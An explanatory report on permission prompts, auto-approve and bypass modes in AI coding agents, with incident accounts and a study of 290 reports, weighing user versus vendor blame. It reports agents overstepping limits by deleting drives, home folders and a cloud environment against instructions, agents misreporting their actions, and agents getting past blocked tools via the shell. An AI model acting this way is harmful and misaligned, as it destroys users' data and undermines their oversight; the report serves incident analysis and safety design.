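# Auto-approve and permission-bypass modes in AI coding agents and the user's share of blame for damage

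## How coding agents ask for permission, and what happens when the asking is switched off

A coding agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out software tasks by reading and editing files and running commands. Well-known examples are Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Antigravity and GitHub's Copilot. A programmer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent works through it in many small steps on the programmer's own machine. Some of those steps can delete files or wipe a database, so most agents can ask for permission before they act, though most also let the user turn these requests off.

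Since 2025, some people have lost data to agents that ran with permission prompts turned off, or that onlookers assumed were running that way. In the argument that followed, some hold that a person who switches off a safety check is responsible for the result, while others blame the companies that designed the switch, chose its defaults and advertised its convenience. Much of the argument depends on which command ran, under which setting, and what else could have stopped it.

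### From a request to a running command

The AI model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot access files directly. A second piece of software, the harness, runs the model's commands and decides whether to ask the user first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, describes how the two work together.

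The user starts the agent in a project folder and types a task. The harness sends the task to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and specifies its inputs. Nothing on the disk has changed yet. The harness then runs the call, refuses it, or shows the user a confirmation prompt to allow or reject it. After running a call, the harness sends the result back to the model, which produces the next call. This cycle repeats until the task is finished, which can take hundreds of rounds.

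The harness's own code runs some tools, such as those that read or edit a file, so it can check the file's location and apply a rule to it. The shell tool, by contrast, accepts any command that a person could type into a terminal, and the harness passes that command to the shell, the operating system's program for running typed commands. A rule that protects a folder from the built-in tools does not apply to shell commands. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which an agent got around a restriction in this way, for example by deleting with the shell's `rm` after the harness had blocked its own delete tool.

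The shell runs the command with the user's own privileges. The operating system controls which files each account may change, and it treats a command started by the harness as coming from the logged-in user. The agent can therefore delete anything the user can delete without a password, including documents, photographs, other projects and files on an attached backup drive.

Before a command gets that far, the harness may put it through several checks. Anthropic says that Claude Code first runs hooks, which are small scripts that can inspect and reject a call. It then applies deny rules, followed by ask rules, which force a prompt. If none of these rejects the call or forces a prompt, the outcome depends on the general setting the user chose for the session. Prompts are common across the industry. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026)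 found approval during a run in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined.

### One cleanup command under four settings

Suppose the user asks the agent to clear out temporary files, and the model responds with `rm -rf tmp`, which deletes the folder `tmp` inside the project. On Linux and macOS, `rm` removes files, `-r` makes it remove a folder and everything in it, and `-f` turns off `rm`'s own confirmation prompts. The command is destructive, meaning that it deletes or overwrites data in a way that is hard or impossible to undo, and programmers use commands like it all the time.

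The command's text alone doesn't show whether it is safe. Wang and colleagues discuss a similar request, to delete all `.tmp` files in a project, and argue that judging it takes knowledge of the project and of how this user works, which no list of forbidden commands contains. A small change to the command can also make it dangerous. The model might have written `rm -rf "$CACHE"/*`, where `$CACHE` stands for a folder name that an earlier step should have filled in. If no step did, the command becomes `rm -rf /*` and starts deleting from the top of the disk, wherever the user's privileges allow.

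In the strictest setting, which Claude Code calls Manual mode, the harness asks every time. The user sees the text `rm -rf tmp` and can approve or refuse it. If the user refuses, the harness reports the refusal to the model and the folder is not deleted. If the user approves, the command goes to the shell, and only the account's own file permissions can still block it. Deleting a small folder takes a fraction of a second, so the user has no time to stop it. The user can also refuse the `$CACHE` version, but has to notice that the variable might be empty.

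An allowlist is a list of commands that may run without asking, and a denylist is a list of commands that may not. Under this setting, the harness compares each command with the list and asks the user only if the list does not cover it. According to *Agent Modes / Settings*, Google's documentation for an early version of Antigravity, an entry matches if its words, split at the spaces, are the first words of the command. An allowlist entry `rm` therefore lets through both `rm -rf tmp` and `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the user's home folder. Even the narrower entry `rm -rf tmp` would allow `rm -rf tmp ../photos`. A denylist entry `rm -rf` stops `rm -rf tmp` but misses `rm -r -f tmp`, which does the same thing.

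Vendors ship their own lists. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 built-in rules for shell commands in Claude Code, 122 in Copilot, 120 in Codex and none in Cursor. All such filters check a command's wording, not its effect. Zhong and colleagues point out that to prevent deletion, a list would have to block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, the equivalent Python function and many other ways to delete a file.

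In permission-bypass mode, the harness sends commands to the shell without checking permissions. `rm -rf tmp` runs immediately, and the user finds out afterwards, if at all. The model can still decline to write a command, and the operating system can still block it for lack of privileges. Some harnesses also keep a final check. Anthropic's documentation, as of 24 November 2026, lists "critical paths" that Claude Code protects in every mode, including the top of the disk, the home folder and the folder the agent is working in. Claude Code prompts the user before running `rm` on one of these paths. It also prompts for the `$CACHE` command, because it treats a deletion under a possibly empty variable as a threat to the whole disk. In the terminal, the harness denies the command if the user doesn't respond within two minutes. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands and covers only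 `rm` and `rmdir`, so it may not stop deletions made in other ways.

A sandbox limits which files and networks a command can reach when it runs. The boundary is set by the operating system or by a container (a sealed-off environment with its own files). Zed's *Sandboxing*, part of the code editor's manual, stresses that this does not rely on the agent following instructions, because the operating system blocks any attempt to reach outside the boundary. Cursor's sandbox lets commands read and write inside the project and keeps them from writing to most places outside it, so the `$CACHE` command would leave the home folder intact. `rm -rf tmp` would still succeed, because `tmp` is inside the boundary, and so would a command that deleted all the source code next to it. Many harnesses also offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, which returns the decision to the user, an allowlist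 or whatever setting is in force.

### Why people want long unattended runs

Asking for permission every time is slow. Wang and colleagues estimate that one request to Claude Code, such as "refactor the authentication module", can set off dozens of prompts, each interrupting the programmer's other work. When Anthropic announced a new mode in March 2026, it wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that with a prompt for every file change and command, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". The company's engineers reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of the prompts, so most prompts delay the agent without changing what it does.

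The products have also added features that are mainly useful when nobody is at the keyboard. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, a tutorial from July 2026, describes a `/goal` command that keeps an agent working until a task is complete and a `/schedule` command that starts tasks at fixed times. Google presents the main Antigravity application as a place to manage several agents in parallel, and someone running four agents would face four streams of prompts. Companies also run agents inside automated build systems, where there may be nobody to answer. When Claude Code runs this way without a chosen mode, it denies every call that needs approval unless a rule already allows it, so a job with the wrong setting gets little done.

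Running a coding agent without approval prompts is much less risky on a machine that holds nothing of value than on a laptop full of personal files. Cursor's cloud agents, for example, each run on a dedicated machine and never ask for approval.

### What the main switches do

Vendors often rename these settings. The table lists the main ones for Claude Code as Anthropic documented them in autumn 2026. The Cursor settings come from Cursor's *Run Modes* as of 24 November 2026. Those for the Antigravity application come from Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept*, an independent guide updated on 30 October 2026, whose writers checked it against Google's documentation.

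| Product and setting | What runs without a prompt | What can still stop a command |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading files | The user |
| Claude Code, acceptEdits | File edits and basic file commands, including `rm`, inside the project | The user, for other commands |
| Claude Code, auto | Actions that a second AI model passes | The second model; deny and ask rules |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | Deny and ask rules; the critical-path check |
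| Cursor, Allowlist | Listed actions; optionally, commands in the sandbox | The user, for everything else |
| Cursor, Auto-review | Listed actions, sandboxed commands, and calls that a second AI model passes | The sandbox, the second model, the user |
| Cursor, Run Everything | Every tool call | Separate protections for deletions and outside files |
| Antigravity, Request Review | File access inside the project | The user, before each terminal command |
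| Antigravity, Default | Commands in the sandbox | The sandbox; the user, outside it |
| Antigravity, Auto (preview) | Commands in the sandbox, and others that pass an automatic review | The sandbox, the review, the user |
| Antigravity, Turbo | Every command, with access to all the user's files | Deny rules |

Claude Code's most permissive mode is called `bypassPermissions`, and starting the program with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` selects the same mode. The user can enable it at launch or in a personal settings file, and an organisation's administrator can also set it, but a settings file inside a downloaded project cannot turn it on. On Linux and macOS, the program will not start in this mode under the root account unless it detects that it is in a sandbox. The mode also weakens plan mode, in which the model is supposed to propose changes without making them. In a terminal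 session where bypass is available, the harness no longer enforces that restriction, so an edit the model attempts while planning goes through.

Anthropic has since added an environment variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that removes the last prompt before an `rm` on a critical path. Several of these details date from 2026 releases, so they don't establish how the same flag behaved in 2025.

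Cursor first called its switch YOLO mode, for "you only live once", and later auto-run. The version without limits is now called "Run Everything". Users could also choose it from the permission prompt. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Where is the terminal command allowlist?*, "Run in Sandbox" applied only to the command on the screen, while "Run Everything" told Cursor to execute all later commands too. On 22 May 2026 Cursor withdrew "Ask Every Time" for new users, who can get the same effect with an empty allowlist. Cursor describes Run Everything as running every call without checks, yet it also lists a File-Deletion Protection setting that can require approval for `rm` even when a mode would otherwise run it automatically. That setting may therefore determine whether Cursor asks a Run Everything user before running `rm -rf tmp`.

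Google launched Antigravity in November 2025 with three settings for terminal commands. On Off, the agent could run only allowlisted commands without asking. On Auto, the agent decided which commands to run without asking. On Turbo, it ran every command without asking except those on the user's denylist. A separate setting controlled whether the agent could view and edit files outside the project.

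By the end of February 2026, an option called "Always Proceed" had appeared as the counterpart of Turbo, with "Request Review" as the cautious alternative. In the bug report *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect* (2026), a user had selected the option and emptied the denylist but still got a prompt for every command. The setting a user chose is therefore weak evidence of what the software did. Silencing the prompts also took more than one setting. The advice in another forum thread, *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, listed four steps, with separate entries for web access and for commands outside the sandbox. The October 2026 presets combine most of these settings into a single choice and bring back the name Turbo, which now covers file access and the web as well as commands.

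Other agents have close equivalents. According to CodeNote's *Giving AI Coding CLIs Full Permission to Run Autonomously*, Codex has `--yolo`, and Gemini CLI, Google's older terminal agent, has `--approval-mode yolo`. For Copilot in the editor, VS Code has a setting that was called `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` in late 2025.

### Why a deletion in the shell is hard to undo

The `rm` command does not offer the reversible deletion that most computer users are used to. Desktop software moves a deleted file to the recycle bin or trash, where it stays until someone empties the bin, but `rm` removes the file's entry from its folder and marks the disk space as free. Recovery programs can sometimes find the contents before new data overwrites them, though a solid-state drive may clear the freed space soon after the deletion.

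Windows commands work the same way. Agentpedia lists `rmdir /s /q` among the dangerous commands that people have seen agents run. The `/s` flag deletes the whole folder tree, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt.

Programmers have a second safety net in version control, usually a program called git, which stores snapshots of a project so that anyone can return to an earlier state. Git protects only work that someone has committed, meaning deliberately saved in a snapshot. The snapshots leave out files that git is set to ignore, which often include local databases and password files. The command `git clean -fdx` deletes the files that git does not track, so git cannot restore them. The snapshots normally sit in a hidden folder inside the project, so a command that deletes the whole project deletes them too, though any copies the user has sent to another machine survive. Git also does not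 protect files outside the project, such as family photographs or tax records.

Zhong and colleagues examined 207 confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks and found that the harm reached beyond the project in 42% of them. Among the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered everything, 31% were easy to repair, often with a single git command, and 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from a backup. The other 40% involved permanent loss, which was total in 23% of cases and partial in 17%. These figures cover overwritten files and leaked passwords as well as deletions. They also come from public complaints, and people are more likely to complain about a loss they could not reverse, so the true share of permanent losses among all agent mistakes is probably lower.

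## What happened in the reported cases, and which had prompts switched off

What a user lost is usually easier to find out than whether they had switched off the confirmation prompts. Most accounts come from the person who lost the files, and many don't mention the setting. Readers then guess, usually that the prompts were off. The user or the vendor has stated the setting outright in only a few cases.

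Most of these losses happened on people's own computers. Other cases involved company systems: Amazon had an outage linked to its Kiro agent, and PocketOS and a customer of the coding service Replit lost databases. Blame in those cases also depends on who gave the agent access to the systems.

### Users who had turned the prompts off

On 27 November 2025, nine days after Google launched Antigravity, the agent deleted everything on the D: drive of a Greek photographer and graphic designer who asked reporters to call him Tassos M. He was not a developer and knew only a little web programming, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). He wanted a program for rating his photographs and sorting them into folders by rating. While building it, the agent tried to clear the project's cache of temporary files. The AI Incident Database's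 *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which empties the whole drive without asking for confirmation.

Zhong and colleagues, whose list of 290 reports includes this one, trace the wrong target to a bug in the handling of quotation marks. A Windows path that contains spaces needs quotation marks, and a command may pass through several programs before it runs. If one of them drops or misreads a quotation mark, the shell can receive only part of the path.

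The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, and Tassos could not recover the files from the drive. He had already copied most of them to another drive. A Google spokesperson told The Register that the company knew of the report and was investigating. The AI Incident Database created its entry four months later, and the entry still records only that Google was investigating.

The evidence that Tassos ran the agent in Turbo mode is good, though not perfect. The Register reports that he did, and that he accepted responsibility when other Reddit users criticised him for it. He added that the designers shared the blame because they had put no guardrail in front of an obviously dangerous command. Zhong and colleagues, however, write in their one-line summary that "SafeToAutoRun bypassed approval". Judging by its name, SafeToAutoRun is a label that the model attaches to commands it classifies as safe,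 which would fit Antigravity's Auto setting at least as well as Turbo. No prompt appeared in either case, but a Turbo user has given up nearly every prompt, while an Auto user has let the agent decide when to ask.

Tassos also asked the agent whether he had ever given it permission to delete the drive, and it replied that he had not. That was true, since he never requested the deletion, but it doesn't show whether he had allowed the agent to run commands without asking him first.

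In the 2025 forum thread *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer*, a user who managed AI programmes at work and used Cursor for personal projects described moving a project from one web framework to another. The agent tried to delete some old files and failed. By the user's account, it then deleted everything on the computer, including Cursor. When another forum member asked about file-deletion protection, the user said it had been off and described "really living in YOLO mode". The denylist had one entry, `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. The user had added it after the agent once ran that command on its own.

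A recovery program helped little, but the user restored everything within hours from copies on Google Drive and GitHub. The forum member who had asked about the protection wrote that such losses were rare, though users occasionally reported them. The member recommended running YOLO mode in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with none of the user's files on it. Nobody in the thread posted the command or a log, so the cause of the loss is less certain than the setting in use.

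In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI discussed "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files (statement republished in Willison 2026). OpenAI found that these deletions were most common when users ran Codex in full access mode with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model would try to set up a temporary folder by redefining `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and would then delete the real home folder by mistake.

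This is stronger evidence than a forum post because OpenAI had investigated the reports. But "most commonly" doesn't rule out losses with some protection on, and OpenAI has an interest in linking the losses to a setting that users chose.

Zhong and colleagues list earlier Codex losses of the same kind. In Full Access mode, the Windows app deleted more than 370 GB of one user's files outside the project, and at least eight other users reported similar deletions. In another report, Codex in full-auto mode deleted personal photographs over two days, even though the user's instruction file restricted deletions to the project. A Cursor user switched off the protection against deletions so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. In a later auto-run session, the agent deleted 90% of the project.

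### Losses where nobody has established the setting

On 8 December 2025 a Reddit user called LovesWorkin reported that Claude Code had deleted the home folder of a Mac. The user had asked it to clean up packages in an old project. Willison (2025) quoted the command, which Claude later found in the user's log: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three targets are ordinary project folders, and `~/` is the user's home folder.

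The command deleted the user's documents, application data and keychain (the Mac's store of passwords), so Claude Code could no longer log in. Docker, which retells the case in its series *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories*, reports that the user recovered nothing because the solid-state drive had already cleared the freed space. Docker sells a sandbox for coding agents, and the series advertises it.

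Many people assumed that the user had started Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The Hacker News thread *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac* (tamnd, 2025) began with a comment about that flag, and a later commenter called the flag the user's downfall. Another guessed that the user had clicked a button allowing every `rm` command. Several doubted that the story was true.

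Near the end of the thread, one commenter wrote that the Reddit author had acknowledged using "yolo mode", and took this to mean the flag. The prompts were therefore probably off, but the report is second-hand, and "yolo mode" is slang rather than the name of a Claude Code setting. Docker explains what the flag does but doesn't say that LovesWorkin used it.

The setting is even less certain in a 2026 Cursor case. A Windows user reported in the forum thread *Critical incident* that the agent had gone outside the project folder, deleted stored Windows credentials, damaged installed programs and deleted the Documents folder, which held important source code. The user offered Cursor the logs but did not publish them.

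Cursor called destructive commands outside the project a known issue. It said the agent runs such a command without confirmation if Auto-Run is on or the command is on the allowlist, but it did not establish whether either was true for this user. In a later post, apparently the same user warned that "you might accept a command" that looks like harmless copying but ends in `rmdir /s /q`, which sounds more like someone who had been approving prompts. Cursor agreed that one quoting mistake in such a command could make it delete the wrong location. It offered to review the logs privately and gave no date for a fix.

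A missing prompt does not prove that an agent deleted the files. In *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS* (2026), a user described twice losing a project and everything else in its parent folder, with "no confirmation prompt". But the user noticed the first loss only afterwards and wondered whether macOS was to blame. Another developer publicly blamed Claude Code for wiping uncommitted work, then later traced the damage to a bug in their own tool.

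On 19 July 2026, Claude Code destroyed about 15% of the archive of the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, India, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* (2026). Udaya Kumar P L, who directs the society's project to record ancient inscriptions, had asked the agent to clear an application's cache. He was working in WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows and by default gives Linux programs access to the Windows drives.

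The agent wrote a command to find each cache folder and start a second shell to empty it. The second shell was supposed to replace `$1` with the folder's name, but because the agent had used double quotation marks, the first shell filled in `$1` while it was still empty. The command became `rm -rf ""/*`, which deletes from the top of the disk, and it went on to the Windows drives. It ran for four minutes until Udaya shut down the Linux system by hand. Recovery tools could list the file names, but the contents were gone, and some of the photographs had been the only record of a site.

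During those four minutes, the agent tried twice to stop the deletion, and a safety classifier blocked both attempts. That is the only clue to the permission setting. A classifier that reviews and blocks actions fits Claude Code's auto mode, though The CyberSec Guru does not name the mode. The account calls for some caution because it is a blog post about an incident that Udaya himself had described in a bug report. According to the post, he had not heard from a human at Anthropic by early September.

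The permission setting is also unknown in two cases from later that summer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (2026) reports that the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script to clean up the junk that agents left in the temporary folder. One version included logic to detect agents that were still running, but Guillemot rejected it as too complicated. The model then started a second copy of itself to check the script for safety. Anthropic's harness flagged the script as risky and moved the work to an older model, Opus 4.8, which ran the safety test. The test deleted 700 GB, including a week's work.

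In September 2026 a Claude Code user lost 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* (2026). The user was repairing software for analysing stock-options data. According to a second TechRadar article, *'I broke something'* (2026), the instructions were to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone.

Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last one rebuilt a test copy of the project that contained 614 junctions, which look like folders in Windows but point elsewhere, in this case to the live files. The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files instead of the intended 7,300 or so. It also destroyed the contents behind the project's git history, so git could list thousands of files but not restore them.

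Reddit users blamed the developer, mostly for keeping no copy on another machine, and the developer has since deleted the post. The same kind of failure was already public. Zhong and colleagues' collection, which ends in March 2026, includes a case where Claude Code followed junctions while removing working copies of a project and deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.

### A wiped C: drive and two accounts of the prompts

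On 21 July 2026 Antigravity deleted the contents of another user's C: drive, including much of Windows. The user had used the agent for months to download scientific journals and process maps. After a minor download error, the user told it to stop, delete the working folders it had created in that session and start again. According to the agent's apology, posted in the forum thread *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), it ran `rmdir /s /q \`. On Windows, a lone backslash means the top of the current drive. The agent had made almost the same mistake on Tassos's D: drive nearly eight months earlier.

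The agent's apology is the only source for that command. The command fits the damage, but models often describe their own actions wrongly. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent made false statements about what had happened, such as invented test results or recovery steps, in 11% of the reports where they knew how it had reacted.

The user gave two accounts of the permission setting. In the first post, they blamed the default configuration, which they said let Antigravity run commands automatically and without supervision. A later post describes a tool that "frequently asks for execution permissions" and a user who keeps granting them because everything has gone well so far. Both accounts could be true if Antigravity ran some commands without asking and requested permission for others. In that case, the user may have approved the destructive command out of habit, or may never have seen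 it.

One person in the thread wrote that Antigravity asks before it runs terminal commands, so the user must have automated the approvals. Another argued that whoever gives an agent unrestricted access bears full responsibility. Neither had seen the user's settings. The user asked Google to examine the session's records, which might show whether a prompt had appeared and who or what had answered it.

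The user also first wrote that decades of files were permanently lost, but later reported recovering most of them from cloud storage. The computer still needed a complete reinstallation of Windows.

### Losses with the prompts reportedly on

The best-known loss with permission prompts reportedly on is Mike Wolak's. On 21 October 2025 he filed issue 10077 in Anthropic's GitHub bug tracker for Claude Code. He was using Ubuntu Linux inside Windows. According to Docker, Claude Code ran the delete command `rm -rf` from the root directory. The logs showed thousands of "Permission denied" messages as the operating system blocked the deletion of its own folders, but all of Wolak's files were deleted. Anthropic labelled the issue a bug and a security matter.

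Docker reports that Wolak was not using `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and that Claude Code failed to recognise what the command would do before he approved it. On that account, he saw a prompt and accepted it. In their entry for the same issue, Zhong and colleagues note that the logs did not capture the exact command, so the logs cannot show what the prompt would have displayed.

A command could also have run without a prompt when the flag was absent, because of an allowlist entry or a bug. Zhong and colleagues list a report that Claude Code's VS Code extension ran every shell command without prompting for approval, although its default mode required it. They also list the opposite fault, in which a user had chosen bypass mode and still got a prompt for every action.

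In the Cursor forum thread *System security failure*, the user clearly saw a prompt. The user had asked the agent to check whether files in one project were used elsewhere, so that unused ones could be deleted. The agent proposed deleting the home folder, and the user accidentally accepted. Backups limited the damage. The user took full responsibility for the click but saw almost no reason for an agent ever to suggest that command. Cursor replied that it was already looking into the problem.

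A user can also approve one action and lose files to another. In early 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general tasks, to organise his wife's desktop. The only permission prompt he described was for deleting temporary Office files, which he approved. According to The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’* (2026), the agent then tried to rename something and deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. Docker puts the loss at 15,000 to 27,000 files. Recovery tools found nothing, but Apple directed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he got the photographs back.

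Zhong and colleagues' list includes approval prompts that failed and at least one that worked. A Claude Code user approved one `rm -rf` after another on configuration files without reading the prompts. A Copilot user asked the agent to move one file, and when it proposed deleting the whole folder, the prompt gave the user the chance to refuse.

### What the study of 290 reports adds

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which agents had misused files or could have done so. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from a US government database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 products, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They also tried to remove duplicates,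 but two of the remaining entries seem to describe the Antigravity wipe of November 2025.

The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses (flaws not shown to have done damage). To find the causes, they labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels and refined their definitions. A report could have several causes.

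| Source of the problem | Reports | Share of 290 | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | 75% | Safeguards that failed (147); rules too loose or too strict for the task (130) |
| Model | 168 | 58% | Wrong actions (130); ignored or forgotten instructions (56); instructions planted by an attacker (21) |
| User's review | 105 | 36% | Actions approved automatically (80); prompts that did not show what a command would do (31) |

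The three totals add up to 491, so the average report involved 1.7 of these sources. A typical combination might be a model that writes a bad command, a filter that doesn't detect it and a user who has turned the prompts off. The totals measure how often each source contributed, not its share of the blame.

The 80 cases attributed to automatic approval are the closest the study comes to a count of cases with prompts off. They can't be read as 80 people who lost data that way, because the cause counts also include the 83 weaknesses. If all 80 were among the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, they would make up 39% of those cases, leaving at least 127 that the researchers did not attribute to automatic approval.

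The users in those 127 cases did not necessarily see a prompt and approve it. Codex and Cursor, for example, let the agent edit files inside the project without asking, so it could overwrite a day's work there under ordinary settings. Overwriting was more common than deletion, at 44% of cases against 39%, and the rest were leaks of passwords and other secrets.

The harness total needs similar caution because the researchers count overly strict rules as a cause, reasoning that these push people to switch protections off. Their list includes complaints that Codex on Windows asked for approval of every shell command, which is a nuisance but doesn't damage files. The researchers also built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. They argue that it is needed because existing harnesses give users too little information and control, and how they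 sort the causes fits that argument. Still, 147 reports of failed safeguards are hard to explain by user carelessness alone.

### Why public reports give no accident rate

These numbers don't show how likely an agent is to destroy data, or how much turning off the prompts raises that risk. A rate requires both the number of accidents and the amount of use, and public reports give only an incomplete count of accidents.

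Taken at face value, the 80 automatic approvals make up 28% of all accidents. Whether turning prompts off changed the risk depends on how much agent work ran without them, which these reports don't show. If 28% of the work ran without prompts, turning them off made no difference to the risk. If 5% did, the accident rate without prompts was about seven times the rate with them. If 60% did, it was about a quarter as high.

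The count of accidents is also skewed towards irreversible losses, and few users report a bad command that they refused. Someone who had turned off the prompts may keep quiet out of embarrassment or leave that detail out, and the response to the 48,000 lost files suggests why. The counts are no more reliable for comparing products. GitHub supplied 71% of the reports, and Anthropic and OpenAI take bug reports for their agents there, while Cursor users often post in Cursor's own forum. Claude Code's 97 reports against Cursor's 37 therefore don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous.

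Stories of trouble-free use don't give the missing figure either. One commenter in the Hacker News thread about the Mac reported working more than 60 hours a week with Claude Code, always with the skip flag, and never losing anything. If the commenter had done that for 40 weeks, that would be at least 2,400 hours without an accident. By the statistical rule of three, 2,400 such hours would still be compatible with one accident every 800 hours.

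The vendors are better placed to work out a rate. Anthropic has counted how often users accept Claude Code's prompts, so it has at least some usage data. To compare the modes, a vendor would have to divide the number of destructive mistakes made in each mode by the number of commands run in it. It would also have to account for the kind of work, since people may turn the prompts off mainly for long tasks or on machines that hold nothing they would miss.

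## The case that the user is at fault

People who blame the user argue that the loss follows from the user's own decisions, even though a model wrote the command. This argument doesn't depend on how often such accidents happen. The harness could have required approval for each command, but the user turned that off. The vendor had warned that an unsupervised agent could destroy data. Only the user knew what was on the disk and how much it mattered, and the user could have backed it up or run the agent on another machine.

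Few people state the whole argument. Most rely on one or two of its steps, and some steps are much stronger than others.

### The user told the agent not to ask

After Antigravity wiped a user's C: drive in July 2026, several people replying in *CRITICAL BUG*, a thread on Google's developer forum, pointed to the tool's permission prompt. "Before executing any commands on terminal, anti gravity asks," one wrote, adding that Antigravity would take no responsibility if the user had automated the answers. Another told the user that "a program is a program, it does what you tell it to do".

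That is true of the shell, which ran exactly the command it received, but the model, not the user, wrote that command. A third person argued that an agent "can never be held accountable", so the human who gives it unrestricted access bears full responsibility. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the people who designed and sold the agent can also be held responsible for what it does.

Blaming the user for turning off the prompts also requires knowing that the user did so. Cursor tends to ask about this when replying to people who lost files. In *Cursor deleted all my files and programs on windows 2 times*, it asked "Was Auto-run mode enabled?" and whether the user had backups. When IAmX (2025) reported a loss in *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation*, Cursor asked whether the setting was Ask, Allowlist or Everything. These are ordinary questions for diagnosing a bug and don't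 amount to an accusation, but they treat the user's setting as central. A reply to michaelbarton in *An option to prevent cursor being allowed to delete at random* called the Auto-Run mode the most impactful setting in such cases and said that more autonomy generally carries more risk.

A reply to the 2025 report *Cursor YOLO deleted everything in my computer* asked whether the user had turned on Cursor's protections for file deletions and for files outside the workspace. Leaving them off counts against the user only if they would have worked. In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, Cursor explained that both protections cover only deletions made with its built-in tools, so a shell command such as `rmdir /s /q` bypasses them. Cursor called the loss "a serious bug" and recommended turning off auto-run until it fixed the bug.

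One user had already described this gap in *Delete file protection doesn't protect agent use system commands to delete files*. In *Cursor just deleted itself + github + more*, another user had turned on both deletion protections, which were off by default, and the agent still deleted their entire Windows profile folder. Choosing auto-run therefore raised the risk, but leaving the deletion protections off may have made no difference.

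### The vendor had stated the risk

In December 2025, a Claude Code user lost a Mac's home folder. The first comment in tamnd's Hacker News thread about the loss said that `--dangerously-skip-permissions` "does exactly what it says" and was a poor choice for anyone who wanted to keep their data, since it "literally has 'dangerously' in its name". The commenter never let an agent delete anything and ran every cleanup command by hand.

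Anthropic's documentation gave a more specific warning than the flag's name. Willison quoted it as saying that letting Claude run arbitrary commands could cause "data loss, system corruption" or the theft of data, and as advising users to run the flag in a container without internet access. Someone who had read that and then used the flag on a personal laptop could not call the loss of files an unforeseeable kind of harm. This leaves open how many users had read it, and labels such as Turbo and Run Everything give less warning than "dangerously" does.

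### The user could have kept copies

Another commenter in the thread about the Mac found the story hard to believe because the user could read logs but apparently hadn't made a backup or used a sandbox. Someone else agreed that the lack of a backup was odd on a Mac, where Apple's backup program, Time Machine, is easy to turn on. Others suggested running the agent under a separate user account without administrator rights, which would largely confine deletions to that account's own files.

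Users on Cursor's forum get the same advice, usually after a loss. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, fegome90-cmd reported losing personal documents in August 2025, and the reply recommended using auto-run only in an isolated environment. In *Critical incident*, Cursor recommended a container, a virtual machine or its cloud agents for risky work, and backups of important local folders. A long-term user told RedIron78, "Enabling Auto-run means that you must make sure to prevent permanent issues," but added that this was not meant to assign blame. RedIron78 agreed that more frequent backups would have been wise, but still wanted Cursor to look for a fix.

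In the 2025 YOLO-mode thread, someone asked the user who had lost files whether they would let an intern who was still learning Linux work on a computer that held all the user's files. The user conceded the point and admitted being "too careless" and trusting written rules for the agent too much.

The argument about backups is the strongest part of the defence because it doesn't depend on the permission setting. People have good reason to keep copies whether or not they use an agent, since disks fail and laptops get stolen. But a backup only reduces a loss. The user whose C: drive Antigravity wiped had most of the files in cloud storage and still spent days repairing the computer. The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. One Hacker News commenter had heard of people whose mistaken `rm` command deleted their backups too, because the backup drive was connected.

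### Amazon's defence of Kiro

Amazon has made a similar argument about its own engineers. It launched the coding agent Kiro in July 2025 and both sells it and uses it internally. In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, was down for 13 hours.

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* relates their account that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the cloud resources and settings on which the service ran. The Japanese technology site @IT adds that the task was to fix a minor bug and that Kiro had operator-level access. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention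 and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

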